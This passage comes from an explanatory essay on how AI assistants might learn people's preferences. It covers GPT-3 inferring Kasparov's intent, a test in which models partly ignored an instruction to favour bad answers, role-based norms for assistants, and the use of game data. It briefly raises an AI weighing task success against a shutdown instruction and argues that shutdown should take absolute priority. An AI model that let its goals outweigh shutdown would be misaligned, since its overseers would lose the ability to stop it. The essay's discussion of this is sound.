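Armstrong agreed about Kasparov. But he had played chess with his young daughter and tried to lose, without making it obvious, to build her confidence. Sometimes she missed the opening he had left her and he won anyway. Someone trying to win and someone trying to lose can make the same moves, and to tell which the player is doing, an observer has to understand what $700,000 in prize money or a discouraged child means to the player. Armstrong argues that language models have learned this understanding from text.

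He tried it on GPT-3, a much older and weaker model than today's. He described Kasparov making a poor queen move and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did when the opponent was Deep Blue, but when the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Changing the opponent reversed the model's conclusion, as it would a person's.

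Armstrong adds two warnings. First, the model works with descriptions, so its words have to refer to the right things in the world. It may write sensibly about "human flourishing" and still apply the phrase to something people wouldn't recognise as flourishing. Second, people have no agreed definition of flourishing that covers every future situation, so a model would have to extend the idea to new cases as they would. Alice's case is a mild version of the first problem. Answering a question about someone who can't pay the rent is easy, but recognising from a list of bank transactions that Alice soon won't be able to pay hers is harder.

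A few examples can't establish how dependable this is. In a harsher test, Pitis and colleagues told models that the goal was to find bad examples, so poor answers should score higher. A model that fully followed this instruction would nearly always disagree with the preferences recorded in the datasets. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with them 39% of the time on one dataset and 31% on another. The instruction-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters agreed 70% and 87% of the time, which suggests that it mostly kept judging answers by its usual standard.

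Those models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. But the researchers had stated the tested exception outright, and the models could presumably recognize a bad answer. As with Gopher's pointless questions about 6 + 2, a model can fail to apply relevant information it has learned.

Text is the most promising source for learning common exceptions, such as rent, illness and bereavement. It is less useful for exceptions peculiar to one person. Alice might gladly miss a rent payment to buy back her grandmother's necklace, and an assistant that relied on what most people would do would try to talk her out of it.

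### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that trying to learn Alice's complete preferences is the wrong aim. Preferences change and depend on context, so when someone's preferences conflict, it is unclear what it would mean to align an assistant with them. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

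One such standard might be that before an assistant spends someone's money, it tells them about any serious consequence they seem to have overlooked. This would be enough to protect Alice's rent. The assistant would tell her about the payment due on Friday and leave the choice to her, so it wouldn't need to predict whether she would choose the flat over the necklace or assume that she had already decided.

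The assistant still has to learn about Alice. It can't tell which consequences are serious without knowing something about her finances and plans, and a warning that helps one person will annoy another. Standards also have exceptions. A good assistant normally answers questions about a shared bank account, but perhaps not when the answer would reveal a surprise party. The proposal therefore shifts some of the difficulty from learning Alice's preferences to interpreting a rule.

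Designers could give a few standards absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues suggest this for an instruction to shut down, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. This makes sense for shutdown, because the instruction is meant for cases where the assistant disagrees with it. Absolute priority would be a poor way to protect the rent, since Alice might reasonably miss a payment to cover an emergency.

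The main objection is that somebody has to choose the standards. A bank might think a good assistant discourages late payments, a jeweller might think a good assistant minds its own business, and the company that builds the assistant has its own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people will contest these standards, and want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. They expect different systems to follow different standards, so that people with different values don't have to agree on a single set.

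This is an attractive answer when people can choose between assistants and understand how they differ. It is weaker when a few companies supply most of them, or when the people affected aren't users at all, like Alice's landlord. Negotiation can also fail, and then someone has to decide. But learning from preferences doesn't avoid this objection, because whoever writes the raters' instructions and decides how to combine their answers also chooses a standard. That choice usually gets less public discussion than an explicit standard, which people can at least dispute.

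### What these approaches do with data from games

Inverse reward design makes sensible but limited use of game data. It would treat a goal learned from Enduro as evidence of what someone wanted on a racetrack with no passengers, but not of what they would want on a road with a carsick child in the back.

It may also suit players better than the methods that watch them play. Nguyen tries to win at racquetball because trying makes for a good match, much as the engineer writes a proxy because it makes for good driving. Winning is the proxy, and evenly matched games with his wife are the training environment. Trying to win those games serves him well whether he ultimately wants victories or close matches, so a program that reasoned this way would remain unsure which he wanted. It would then have a reason to ask before accepting free lessons on his behalf, unlike a program that assumed he wanted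 victories because he played to win. The 2017 experiments didn't test anything like this, and the program would need to be told, or work out, that it was watching a game.

Context-conditioned models can also use data from games if each judgment is stored with its context. The contractors in 2017 followed an instruction sheet when they judged clips of the driving game Enduro. If the sheet is part of the input, a model can learn that overtaking is good under one instruction and bad under another, without inferring that people like fast driving. The model learns from these judgments how to apply a stated goal, but they can't show how people choose without one. This approach therefore also needs data from ordinary life, including months when people's lives are going badly.

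For assistants that ask questions, games are mainly a place to practise and to measure progress. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) includes a test in which a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant has to work out how to help from what the person says and does. In another test, the pair set a table or prepare ingredients in a simulated home. The skill of combining someone's words with their actions could plausibly carry over to real errands. The short list of possible goals makes the test easy to score, but an assistant won't have such a list outside the game.

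Knowledge from text has almost nothing to do with game data, except that a model can use it to recognise when someone is playing. It is the only approach here that could have led a model to consider rent without Alice or a designer mentioning it first, or a previous mistake revealing that it mattered.

A norm-based approach would discard the content of game judgments but keep the method of collecting them. Raters who follow an instruction sheet judge how good something is of its kind, which is useful for learning what makes a good assistant but less so for learning what the raters want for themselves. Researchers would need to change what they ask about. For example, they could show raters how several assistants handled Alice's request and ask which behaved best, as long as the raters could also see her bank balance.
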